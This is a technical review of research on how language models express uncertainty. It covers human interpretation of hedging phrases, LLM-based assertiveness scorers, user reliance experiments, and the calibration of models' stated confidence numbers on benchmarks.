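Psychologists have long asked people to translate phrases such as "likely" into probabilities. In 1985, Budescu and Wallsten published a study of how consistently people do this. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) cites it among the work showing that the translation depends on context, including what the listener thinks of the speaker and how serious the event is.

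Belem and colleagues surveyed 94 people in the United States, keeping the context as neutral as they could. Participants read sentences like "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and rated how probable the statement was from Maria's perspective. Participants couldn't know whether the statement was true, so their own knowledge had little influence. Each person rated 14 phrases twice, on a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 5.

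As a group, participants gave stronger phrases higher numbers, and their most common answers for "very likely" and "very unlikely" added up to 100. But individual answers varied a lot. On average, the most common number for a phrase made up only 27.6% of the answers, and two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer 17.6% of the time. The average person's rating of a phrase was about 9 points away from the group's.

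Language model researchers often use two other collections as their human reference. One is Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey of 123 people on 18 phrases. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, object that 18 phrases are too few to represent how people hedge in conversation. The other is a meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues (2022), which pools earlier studies of 35 phrases. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, turned the meta-analysis averages into a scale. The table shows four steps of that scale beside the reliance rates from Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

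| Phrase | Range on the scale | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "possible" | 40–55% | 20% |
| "likely" | 55–70% | 68% |
| "quite likely" | 70–80% | 76% |
| "certain" | 90–100% | 92% |

The ranges are narrow because they come from averages. Vogel and colleagues' confidence intervals show how precisely the studies estimate the average reader's judgment, so they shrink as more people take part, however much those people disagree. The last column gives a better idea of the disagreement, since about a third of participants wouldn't rely on an answer worded with "It is likely". Responses can also differ between near-synonyms. Only 24% of participants relied on "It is probable", compared with 68% for "It is likely".

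Perceived probability also differs from assertiveness. "Impossible" is at the bottom of Eikema and colleagues' scale, yet "It is impossible that Dar es Salaam is the capital" sounds completely sure. The distinction matters little when a model hedges its own answer, as in "It's possibly Dodoma", because a low probability then goes with a tentative tone. But when a text argues against a claim, a scorer that rates how probable the claim sounds will score a firm denial as doubt.

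### Fitting a distribution to each phrase

Suppose two phrases both have an average rating of 70%, but nearly everyone rates the first between 65% and 75%, while ratings of the second range from 40% to 95%. Reporting only the average would hide this difference, even though a writer who uses the second phrase can't predict how a given reader will interpret it.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, keep this information by fitting a Beta distribution to each phrase. The Beta distribution is a family of curves over the interval from 0 to 1, with two parameters:

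$$p(x) \propto x^{\alpha-1}(1-x)^{\beta-1}$$

The mean is $\mu = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The sum $\kappa = \alpha+\beta$, called the concentration, is higher when the ratings agree more closely. The standard deviation follows from the two:

$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

A Beta distribution with a mean of 0.7 has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points when its concentration is 40, and about 20 when its concentration is 4. If both shape parameters are below 1, the curve is highest at the two ends, which suits a phrase that some readers take as near certainty and others as near ignorance. But the curve can't have two peaks inside the interval, so it can't show the split when half of readers put a phrase at 30% and the other half at 60%.

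To collect ratings, Yeh and colleagues had a language model write 20 sentences using each phrase, based on statements such as "The neighbour is home." Three small models then each scored every sentence three times, giving up to 180 scores per phrase. To rewrite an answer at a target level of confidence, their system finds the phrases whose fitted curves are closest to that target and has a model work them into the answer.

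They also use the curves to measure how badly an answer misleads its readers. The measure treats the curve $S$ as the readers' belief, updates it to $S^*$ with the news that the answer was right or wrong, and multiplies the size of the change by the concentration:

$$\text{FD} = (\alpha+\beta)\cdot \text{KL}(S^*\,\|\,S)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. In one test, wrong answers with a mean of 0.81 and a concentration of about 26 scored 2.93 on average, while wrong answers with a mean of 0.66 and a concentration of 1 scored 0.49. Yeh and colleagues call this measure Faithfulness Divergence, but it compares confidence with correctness, so it is closer to a measure of calibration than of faithfulness to the model's internal uncertainty.

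The main weakness is that the "readers" are models. The 180 scores vary across sentences, across the three models and across repeated runs of the same model, and none of this variation is the same as disagreement between people. The models' scores follow human ratings closely, with a rank correlation of 0.85, but the prompt included human rating profiles from the same collection that served as the test. A correlation between average scores also can't show whether the models disagree about the phrases that divide people. They may not, since most models' answers in Belem and colleagues' survey varied much less than people's.

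The human ratings behind that test also understate disagreement. Tao and colleagues collected five ratings for each of 10,000 expressions of uncertainty written by language models. They then identified workers who had followed the instructions, calculated the mean and standard deviation of those workers' ratings at each confidence level, and discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from the mean. Only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings remained, about a quarter. If all the ratings had followed the same bell curve, about two thirds would have remained. Only 1,622 expressions still had the required three ratings.

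Some of the discarded ratings were careless, such as a score of 100 for a refusal to answer. But the same filter also removes a careful reader who takes "probably" to mean 50%. Because the benchmark keeps only consensus readings, it is useful for testing average scores but unsuitable for estimating how much readers differ.

### Scoring with a language model

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so most studies ask a language model to judge how sure a text sounds. Yona and colleagues, for instance, prompt a model for a numeric decisiveness score, which can separate weak hedges from strong ones. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) asks the judge how likely the statement is to be true from the speaker's perspective, considering the hedging words. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick gave higher scores to "almost certain" than to "unlikely", and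 the study concluded that it was a reliable judge. This is a minimal test, because a judge could rank the phrases correctly and still score them all 20 points too high.

Eikema and colleagues compared GPT-5's ratings of 100 answers with their own hand labels and found a rank correlation of 0.92. The test was fairly easy, because the answers came from a model they had trained to use the phrases on their scale, and the hand labels followed the same scale. This result shows that GPT-5 can apply the scale, but not that it can predict how ordinary readers would react to less standard wording.

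Tao and colleagues' benchmark is harder because its expressions are more varied. The typical error in this table is the square root of the mean squared error, in points on a 100-point scale:

| Scorer | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini with a decisiveness prompt | 385 | 20 |
| GPT-5 with a decisiveness prompt | 278 | 17 |
| GPT-5 with a direct prompt | 183 | 14 |
| Small model trained on labels from language models | 85 | 9 |
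| Small model trained on human ratings | 51 | 7 |

The small model, built on a compact text encoder called DistilRoBERTa, also costs almost nothing to run. But its human training data came from the same survey and had passed the same filter as the test data, so it could learn how these particular workers used the scale, while the prompted models could not. Changing the prompt reduced GPT-5's error by a third, so two studies that use the same judge with different prompts may not be comparable.

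Assertiveness ratings need a separate rule for refusals. Tao and colleagues told their workers to give 0 to answers such as "I am sorry, but I can't definitively answer that." In their prompt, Yeh and colleagues ask for a score near 100 if the answer firmly points out that there isn't enough information. A model that often declines in this way would seem very tentative under the first rule and very assertive under the second.

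### Bias from the judge's own knowledge

A judge's score should depend only on the wording, but it may also depend on whether the judge takes the statement to be true. Belem and colleagues tested this with 60 easy trivia statements, half true and half false, using a prompt that asked what the *speaker* believed. Across the six best-performing models, the average score was 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones with the same phrases. For "possible", the gap reached 49.5 points. On a further 400 school science statements, nine of the ten models showed a significant gap, ranging from about 6 to 17 points. The gap was much smaller for people.

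This bias can make a model's tone seem to track its accuracy when it doesn't. Suppose a model answers two questions with "It's possibly X", and only one answer is right. A judge that knows both answers will tend to score the right one as more assertive, even though the wording is identical. If the judge and the model have both wrongly learned that Dar es Salaam is Tanzania's capital, the judge will exaggerate how sure the model sounds when it hedges that answer. A judge from another developer would help only if it hadn't learned the same falsehood, and it would still favor right answers that it knows.

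Yeh and colleagues tell their three judges, which are also among the five models they evaluate, not to use prior knowledge. In Belem and colleagues' tests, however, asking for the speaker's view wasn't enough to remove the bias. A safer approach is to replace the answer with a placeholder before scoring, so that the judge sees "It's possibly X" whether the answer is right or wrong. Researchers can also measure the bias directly by giving the judge the same hedge with a right and a wrong answer. Belem and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier. Newer judges may do better, but each one needs checking.

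### A scorer for longer texts

Most of these tests use single sentences. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, built a scorer for longer passages. They gathered 800 texts in equal shares from five sources:

- arguments by people and language models from an Anthropic study of persuasion
- reader comments from the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*
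- persuasive posts from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's views
- explanations by Llama 3-8B of whether political statements are true
- descriptions of scientific findings from an earlier dataset by Pei and Jurgens

Fourteen coders rated assertiveness from 0 (hesitant) to 10 (no room for doubt). Each coder's ratings correlated with the average rating at between 0.50 and 0.81, with a mean of 0.70. The average includes the coder's own ratings, which raises these correlations. If all 14 rated the same texts, the correlation between two coders would be only about 0.45 on average. The average of many coders' ratings can still be a good standard for judging a scorer, but a single coder's ratings are a weak one.

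Ghafouri and colleagues compared nine scorers, two of which they added in March 2025. On a random test set, GPT-4o with further training on the ratings had less than half the error of earlier methods, including one that worked from individual marker words. To see how well the scorers coped with unfamiliar text, they also trained on four sources and tested on the fifth. These are the average errors over the five sources:

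| Scorer | Mean squared error (standardized) |
|---|---|
| Pei and Jurgens' model, further trained | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trained | 1.98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained on rounded ratings | 1.75 |
| Pei and Jurgens' original model | 1.71 |
| GPT-4o, prompted only | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o, trained | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o, trained on rounded ratings | 1.08 |
| Llama-3.2-11B, trained on rounded ratings | 0.87 |

Even the best scorers here are far from exact. If standardizing means giving both the scores and the ratings a variance of 1, an error of 1.08 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.46 with the coders, and an error of 0.87 to a correlation of about 0.57. Training also doesn't guarantee an improvement on new material. Pei and Jurgens' model became worse on average after further training, mostly because its error on the Reddit posts was very large.

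Ghafouri and colleagues then compared tone with confidence. GPT-4 judged political statements that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had already rated, explained each verdict and gave an uncertainty score. The researchers adjusted these scores to match observed frequencies and called the result internal certainty, although it is recalibrated stated confidence. The adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.3 with the assertiveness of the explanations, as scored by the trained GPT-4o.

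They then surveyed 467 people in the United States. GPT-4o had rewritten each explanation in a less assertive and a more assertive version, and each person rated four explanations, for 1,868 ratings in total. The rank correlations were:

| Comparison | All versions | Less assertive | Original | More assertive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer and readers | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Certainty and scorer | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
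| Certainty and readers | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The scorer's scores agree reasonably well with readers' ratings overall, partly because the differences between versions were deliberately large. Among the less assertive versions, the scores had almost no relation to readers' ratings. Researchers therefore shouldn't rely on this scorer to rank hedged explanations.

The low correlations with certainty are weaker evidence that the model's tone misrepresents its confidence than Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, for two reasons. First, the rewriting changed the tone of two thirds of the explanations but not their certainty scores, which would weaken any natural link between tone and certainty. Second, the paper's appendix defines the certainty score as the predicted probability that the statement is *true* and treats 50% as the point of greatest doubt. A score of 3% then means the model is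 nearly sure the statement is false, so a firm explanation would be appropriate. If the correlations use this score unchanged, a model with a perfectly suitable tone could still produce a correlation near zero. A better comparison would use the score's distance from 50%.

### Whether people rely on the answer

Zhou and colleagues measured whether people relied on an answer rather than how they rated it. Participants played a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin about national capitals that few people would know. In the first experiment, 25 people each saw 106 questions with only the opening words of Marvin's replies, so the plausibility of the answer couldn't influence them. They relied on 89% of the replies with strengtheners, 86% of the plain statements and 10% of the replies with weakeners.

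The figure for weakeners depends on the wording. Many of these openings hedged twice, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", which had a reliance rate of only 4%. The rate was 16% for "Maybe it's" alone and much higher for milder phrases, such as 64% for "I believe it's".

Three new groups of 25 players then played 50 rounds each, this time with feedback. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. For the first group, strengtheners always came with right answers and weakeners with wrong ones. These players made the correct choice in 97% of rounds. By the end, they relied on nearly every answer with a strengthener and almost none with a weakener.

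Marvin gave the second group five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 rounds. Players relied on these answers 73% of the time, and their accuracy over those rounds was 76%. In the remaining 30 rounds, the markers were reliable again, but accuracy reached only 86%. The errors also made players more likely to rely on answers with weakeners (9% of the time instead of 3%). The third group saw five right answers with weakeners. Their accuracy dropped further at first, to 66%, but recovered to 98%.

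A few overconfident errors did more lasting damage than the same number of underconfident ones. The groups were small, though, and Zhou and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove careless players, which may also have removed some of the people most confused by the errors. They followed the effect over 30 rounds of a single game, so the experiment can't show whether it would persist for days.

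In the first experiment, readers' reliance on plain statements was 96% of the way from their reliance on statements with weakeners to their reliance on statements with strengtheners. A lexicon score that subtracts hedges from strengtheners gives a plain statement 0, the same as a text with one of each, which makes it look far less assertive than readers' behavior suggests. A missing marker must therefore count as confidence. Yeh and colleagues count it this way in their prompt, which specifies a score near 100 for a sentence with no hedge. This choice largely determines how assertive the chatbots of 2023 appear, because at least 95% of their answers had no marker unless a prompt encouraged them.

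People who rely on a plain statement without checking it may read it as confident, or they may trust a computer unless it gives them a reason not to. Their reliance therefore doesn't prove that they read the statement as confident.

### Differences between languages

Scores from English readers don't carry over to other languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, GPT-4o's markers were mostly hedges in Japanese and mostly strengtheners in German and Mandarin, according to human ratings. Three proficient speakers of each language rated the expressions from 1 to 7, and the researchers grouped the ratings into weak, moderate and strong. Agreement was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45 in English and 0.26 in Mandarin. Raters disagreed most about whether an expression was moderate or strong, so the very high share of strengtheners in Mandarin is probably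 the least reliable of these results.

In the same study, 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese played a similar trivia game, with 30 questions in English and 30 in their other language. Reliance on answers with strengtheners was 55% in French, 62% in German, 66% in English and 79% in Japanese. The Japanese speakers relied on answers with every kind of marker, including hedges, more in Japanese than in English. A plausible explanation is that hedges are so common in Japanese that readers have learned to discount them. Counting hedges would therefore exaggerate how cautious a Japanese answer seems to its readers.

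People also relied somewhat less on plain statements in German and French than in English, so scorers need to set even the score for a missing marker separately for each language.

The study also multiplies how often people relied on answers with strengtheners by the share of those answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives a risk of 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These figures apply only to answers with strengtheners, which are less common in Japanese, so they don't establish that Japanese speakers rely on more wrong answers overall.

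## Asking the model to state its confidence as a number

Researchers can ask a model to state how sure it is as a number. Judging how sure an answer sounds requires readers, or a scorer that imitates them, but a stated number doesn't require anyone to interpret the wording. This method also works with commercial models that don't reveal their token probabilities. However, the number is also text that the model generates, and it can change with the wording of the request and with the model's training.

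### Five ways to ask

The main designs differ in how many requests they need and in what the model has to rate. Applied to Tanzania's capital, they look like this:

| Design | Sample prompt |
|---|---|
| Answer and number together | "What is the capital of Tanzania? After your answer, state your confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100." |
| Number in a second turn | Once the model has answered: "What is the probability that your answer is correct? Reply with a number between 0 and 1." |
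| Several candidates | "List your five best guesses for the capital of Tanzania, with the probability that each one is right." |
| Labelled classes | Once the model has answered: "How confident are you? Choose from very low, low, somewhat low, medium, somewhat high, high and very high." |
| Repeated requests | The first prompt, sent five times with instructions that range from very cautious to very confident. The researcher averages the five numbers. |

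The combined request, which asks for an answer and a confidence number together, needs the fewest model calls. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) used its wording to test small models. The model writes its answer first, so the number can depend on that answer.

Asking for confidence in a second turn lets the researcher change the request while keeping the answer fixed. The researcher can also supply the answer. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, took the multiple-choice option to which the model assigned the highest likelihood, showed it to the model as the selected answer, and asked for the probability that it was correct.

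Asking the model for several candidate answers makes it divide its confidence among them. It might give Dodoma 60%, Dar es Salaam 35% and Arusha 5%. The total shouldn't exceed 100%, because only one answer can be right.

With labelled classes, the researcher has to convert each label into a number, and studies do this differently. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) spaced the seven labels in the table evenly, from 0 for "very low" to 1 for "very high". In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) offered 13 phrases and took their values from Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey of human readers, in which "almost certain" corresponds to 0.95 and both "likely" and "probably" correspond to 0.7. A model that always picks the top label therefore has a confidence of 1 in the first study and 0.95 in the second.

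### From trained numbers to prompted ones

Lin, Hilton and Evans showed in 2022 that a language model could learn, with further training, to state probabilities that matched its accuracy well. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that models with preference training could state probabilities that were better calibrated than their token probabilities when simply prompted to do so. Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of asking and found that overconfidence persisted. They suggested that models might be imitating how people talk about confidence.

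The advantage Tian and colleagues found for stated numbers over token probabilities seems to depend on the model, so it isn't safe to assume it for a new one. Proskurina and colleagues later compared the two measures in three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on three sets of questions. The stated number had the higher calibration error in eight of the nine comparisons and tied in the ninth.

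### How the request affects the answers

A request for confidence can change the answers it is supposed to rate. Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026), in *DirEAG*, compared several designs on mathematical problems. These are their results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, for two small open models:

| Model | Request | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | One answer and number | 75.8% | 0.215 | 0.708 |
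| Qwen2.5-7B | Five candidates | 58.5% | 0.302 | 0.855 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Average of five requests | 89.9% | 0.105 | 0.846 |
| Mistral-7B | One answer and number | 52.6% | 0.451 | 0.542 |
| Mistral-7B | Five candidates | 7.3% | 0.818 | 0.552 |
| Mistral-7B | Average of five requests | 63.5% | 0.059 | 0.849 |

Asking Mistral-7B for five candidate answers at once reduced its accuracy from 53% to 7%, probably because a list of guesses doesn't let the model work through the problem. A study that reported only the calibration error of 0.818 would suggest that the model is very bad at judging its own answers, when the prompt had mainly made its arithmetic much worse.

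Averaging over five requests did much better. Choosing among the five answers raised accuracy. Some of the prompts also told the model to be cautious, which lowers the average number and so reduces the calibration error of any overconfident model. But AUROC rose a lot for both models, and lowering every number equally wouldn't improve it. The five reports probably varied more on problems that were difficult for the models. Averaging takes five times as many requests as asking once.

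Cacioli found a more extreme side effect with labelled classes. One prompt offered ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and told the model to classify how likely "the answer above" was to be correct. Five of the seven models then got fewer than 5% of trivia questions right, although the models had scored 59–76% with the numeric prompt. The other two rarely produced a reply that the program could parse. The instruction came before the question, when there was no answer above it, so many models may have replied with a class instead of an answer. This failure of one prompt doesn't show that labels are worse than numbers, but it is a reason for studies to report accuracy with and without the confidence request.

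### Rewording the request

A useful number shouldn't depend on whether the researcher asks for "confidence" or "certainty". Xia and colleagues tested this with 11 models and 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. They defined robustness as

$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{SD}_i$$

where $\text{SD}_i$ is the standard deviation of the confidence scores for question $i$ across different prompts, counting only prompts that led to equivalent answers. A value of 1 means that the scores never changed.

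They first varied the instruction to answer the question, in ten ways, and kept the later request for confidence the same. Robustness was 0.986. They then varied only the request for confidence, using seven versions:

- three scales for "probability": 0 to 1, 0% to 100%, and 0 to 10
- the words "confidence" and "certainty" in place of "probability"
- a list of 13 phrases
- the same phrases as lettered options

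Robustness fell to 0.913, meaning that the typical spread of a model's scores on the same question grew from 1.4 to 8.7 percentage points. A spread that large matters when a system forwards every answer scored below, say, 90% to a human.

The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because the model usually received the same question, an equivalent answer and an identical request for confidence. Part of the drop to 0.913 may come from converting phrases into numbers. A model that states 100% and picks "almost certain" from the list gets two different scores, even though it chose the maximum both times. The "certainty" prompt, as printed in the study, also uses a scale of 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, so the wording is not the only change.

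Scores from the different numeric scales and from the different words correlated better with each other than with scores from the lists of phrases. Larger models were more consistent. But a model that is consistent on average can still be erratic on single questions. A 123-billion-parameter model from Mistral was asked about the element with the symbol Ti, using ten phrasings of the instruction to answer. It gave the same answer every time, but stated 100% confidence five times and 0% five times. The question wrongly gave the element's atomic number, 22, as its atomic weight, and the model may have reacted to that mistake only some of the time.

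High robustness isn't enough, since a model that always states 95% is perfectly robust. Xia and colleagues therefore also measured sensitivity, which is how much more the confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. Sensitivity was only 0.03 to 0.08 for stated numbers, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.18 to 0.28 when the researchers used the probability that the model assigned to "True" after seeing its answer. Stated confidence also differed by about the same amount between two answers whether or not one was right and the other wrong.

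The number therefore seems to depend more on the question than on the answer. Such a number can still score well. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues based a confidence score only on how hard each question was, and it had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A score like this would help a user decide which questions need checking, but not choose between "Dodoma" and "Dar es Salaam".

### Reports piled up near the maximum

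Small models often give nearly the same number every time. Cacioli preregistered the hypotheses and put 524 trivia questions to each of seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On average, 91.7% of a model's confidence ratings were 95 or higher, and the lowest share for any model was 72.4%. Two models never gave a rating below 50 in more than 500 answers, although even the most accurate model in the study got about a quarter of the questions wrong.

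AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, slightly to moderately above chance. The few answers below the ceiling accounted for most of this.

Researchers who have a set of solved questions can often correct an overconfident scale afterwards. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers $a$ and $b$ and converts each confidence $c$ into

$$c' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a + b\,\text{logit}(c))}}, \qquad \text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

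Xu and colleagues used this as the last step of a method that also learns how to weight the five requests. The method reduced Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on GSM8K from 0.105 to 0.028. But the formula gives equal inputs equal outputs, so if a model states 95% for two answers and only one is right, Platt scaling can lower both numbers but can't separate them. This is why Cacioli treats the ceiling as a failure of validity and not just of calibration.

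The results apply to small models given one minimal prompt, with no randomness in sampling. Averaged over the seven models, the confidence numbers did contain some information. They were lower on harder questions, with a correlation of 0.50 between a question's mean confidence and how easy it was. Cacioli also cites Kumaran and colleagues (2026), who found that Gemma 3 27B, a larger Google model, gave more graded reports.

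### Training the ceiling away

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to fix the problem in Gemma 3 4B. Before training, 97.7% of its reports were at the ceiling and its AUROC was 0.554. The plan, again registered in advance, had three steps:

1. Collect ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and count how many are right.
2. Convert the count into a target confidence, from 5% for no right answers to 95% for ten.
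3. Train the model to give its most common answer followed by the target number.

The plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. This left 1,107 questions. In 963 of them all ten answers were right, so the target for those was 95%, and the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. After training, AUROC fell to 0.509, the ceiling rate rose to 98.4%, and accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered plan, the project should have stopped there.

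Cacioli then ran an exploratory version without the filter. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. It was 0.501 in a control that shuffled the same targets among the questions, so practising the format doesn't explain the improvement. But the model had learned to state just two numbers. It gave 5% to 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right, and 95% to 498 answers, of which 77.1% were right. This helps sort answers into likely right and likely wrong, but the ECE comes to about 0.18. Accuracy again fell by 7.5 points. On MMLU questions, which weren't in the training, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

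The training targets depended on the answer key, although the title credits self-consistency. A wrong answer repeated ten times got a target of 5%. The training therefore taught the model which kinds of question it tends to get right, something repeated sampling alone can't reveal. Computing the ten-answer signal, for which Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999, also requires already knowing the right answers.

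### Effects of instruction tuning

Two studies from 2026 compared stated confidence in base models and their instruction-tuned versions, with seemingly conflicting results. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuning made calibration much worse, but Proskurina and colleagues found that it often reduced the calibration error. The difference comes mostly from which answers the models had to rate.

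Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six pairs of base and tuned open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU. They had each model rate all four options of every question, one at a time. The ECE of the stated percentages averaged 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models in their usual chat format. Three of every four options are wrong, so a well-calibrated model's ratings would average 25%, and anything that raises the ratings increases this error.

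Proskurina and colleagues had models rate only the option they had selected, which was right 57–85% of the time. Tuning also increased mean stated confidence in all nine combinations of model and question set. But several base models' stated confidence had been far below their accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B answered 82.2% of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, correctly both before and after tuning. Its mean stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%, much closer to its accuracy, and its ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.085. ECE fell in six of the nine combinations and rose in three.

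Both studies found that tuning raises the model's stated confidence. Whether calibration improves depends on how high that confidence was before tuning and how often the rated answers are right. The ARC-Easy result doesn't mean that the tuned Llama judges its answers better, because raising its confidence from about 50% to about 90% on every question would have had nearly the same effect.

However, tuned models don't always state high confidence. The tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B stated an average confidence of 39.0% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, but got 82.5% of them right. In Cacioli's study, the same model stated 95% or more for at least 72% of its trivia answers. The questions, prompts and technical settings all differed, but a contrast this large is a good reason to specify how a model was asked for its confidence when reporting it.

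Proskurina and colleagues also had each model write five explanations for every question. After tuning, the explanations were more similar to each other in all nine cases. Variety of wording, measured by the share of distinct word pairs, rose in some cases and fell in others. Neither measure changed consistently with calibration, so five similar explanations from a tuned model are weaker evidence for an answer than they might seem.

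### Rating an answer as its author

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether tuned models rate an answer higher when it appears to be their own. They placed the same answer in either the assistant's earlier message or the user's message, then asked for confidence. The models' average confidence was higher for the assistant's answer, by 18 points with percentages and 27 points with verbal labels. The four ratings for a question should add up to 100%, but depending on the method, they totaled about 198–315% for the assistant's answers and 135–243% for the user's.

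GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, showed the same pattern, with gaps of 11 points for percentages and 22 for labels. The six open models also showed it on mathematical problems, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without listed options. If the models had been flattering the user, the result would have been the opposite. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct.

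The study recommends presenting the model's answer as if the user had supplied it, and this reduced the calibration error. But most of the rated answers in the main experiment were wrong by design, so any method that lowers stated confidence across the board would reduce the error. The study reports no AUROC, so it doesn't show that the models got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The two prompts also differed slightly in wording (one asked about "your answer", the other about "the answer"), which may explain part of the difference in error.

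### Better scores from better answers

A model's expected calibration error (ECE) can shrink when it answers more questions correctly, even if its stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer. If 50% of its answers are right, its ECE is 0.4. If a later version gets 80% right and states the same confidence, its ECE is 0.1. The AUROC is 0.5 in both cases.

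The tuned Llama-3.1-8B in Proskurina and colleagues' study comes close to this:

| Questions | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 82.2% | 90.4% | 0.085 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.9% | 91.1% | 0.159 |
| MMLU | 68.4% | 91.8% | 0.237 |

The stated confidence barely changes, and the error is almost exactly the gap between that confidence and the accuracy. Xia and colleagues found the same effect in averages over 11 models. The ECE of stated numbers was 0.15 on SciQ, an easy science question set, and 0.61 on PopQA, which asks about more obscure facts. AUROC was nearly the same on both, at 0.64 and 0.66.

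Errors in a benchmark's questions and answer keys can inflate a model's measured calibration error. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty items in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, and tested the same models on the old and new versions. On the revised items, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 19% to 49%, and its calibration error fell from 74 to 45 points.

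### Calibration scores on Humanity's Last Exam

The benchmark asks each model for both an answer and a confidence estimate. Its calibration error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. When the benchmark first appeared, models typically scored below 10%, with calibration errors above 80 points. The later figures below come from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard of August 2025; an encyclopedia article of the same name that gives Scale's results for February 2026; and Scale Labs' leaderboard of the same name after its September 2026 update.

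| Date | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Highest accuracy | 25.3% | 50 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 |
| February 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |
| September 2026 | Highest accuracy | 54.8% | 39 |
| September 2026 | Second highest | 46.5% | 20 |
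| September 2026 | Third highest | 46.4% | 51 |

Between August 2025 and September 2026, the best accuracy rose by almost 30 points, while the leading model's calibration error fell by only 11 points. The newer leader most likely states higher confidence than the older one, which offset much of the improvement from its better answers. If it had stated the same confidence as the older model, its calibration error would probably have been much lower.

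The models in second and third place in September 2026 had nearly identical accuracy but errors of 20 and 51, so accuracy can't explain the difference. If the gap between stated confidence and accuracy is similar at every level of confidence, the mean stated confidence is roughly accuracy plus error, or about 67% for one model and 97% for the other. Some models of this strength therefore state much more realistic numbers than others. However, a low error doesn't show that the numbers separate right answers from wrong ones, and the leaderboard doesn't include AUROC, which would measure this.

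The way the benchmark was built also makes overconfidence look worse. The organizers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed. Even a perfectly calibrated model that answers many questions with 90% confidence would look very overconfident if it were scored only on the ones it got wrong. The effect is strongest for the models used in the selection and weaker for later ones. Wrong answer keys have a similar effect, because they count some confident right answers as errors. A July 2025 investigation by FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

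### Other tests of frontier models in 2026

Results on other tasks vary a lot. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (September 2026), two frontier models estimated probabilities for facts about road accidents from police reports. Across 2,465 judgments, one model's calibration error was 0.0027. The other's was between 0.02 and 0.03, which is still small but roughly ten times as large. The evidence is in the text the model reads, which probably makes this task easier to judge than a question that relies on memory.

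The same model can also be well calibrated on one task and poorly calibrated on another. In May 2026, *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* reported ECEs of 0.033 for GPT-5.4 and 0.022 for Claude S4.5 on multiple-choice questions about the mechanisms behind future findings. Every model was overconfident when assessing whether a scientific advance was feasible, with ECEs between 0.16 and 0.31.

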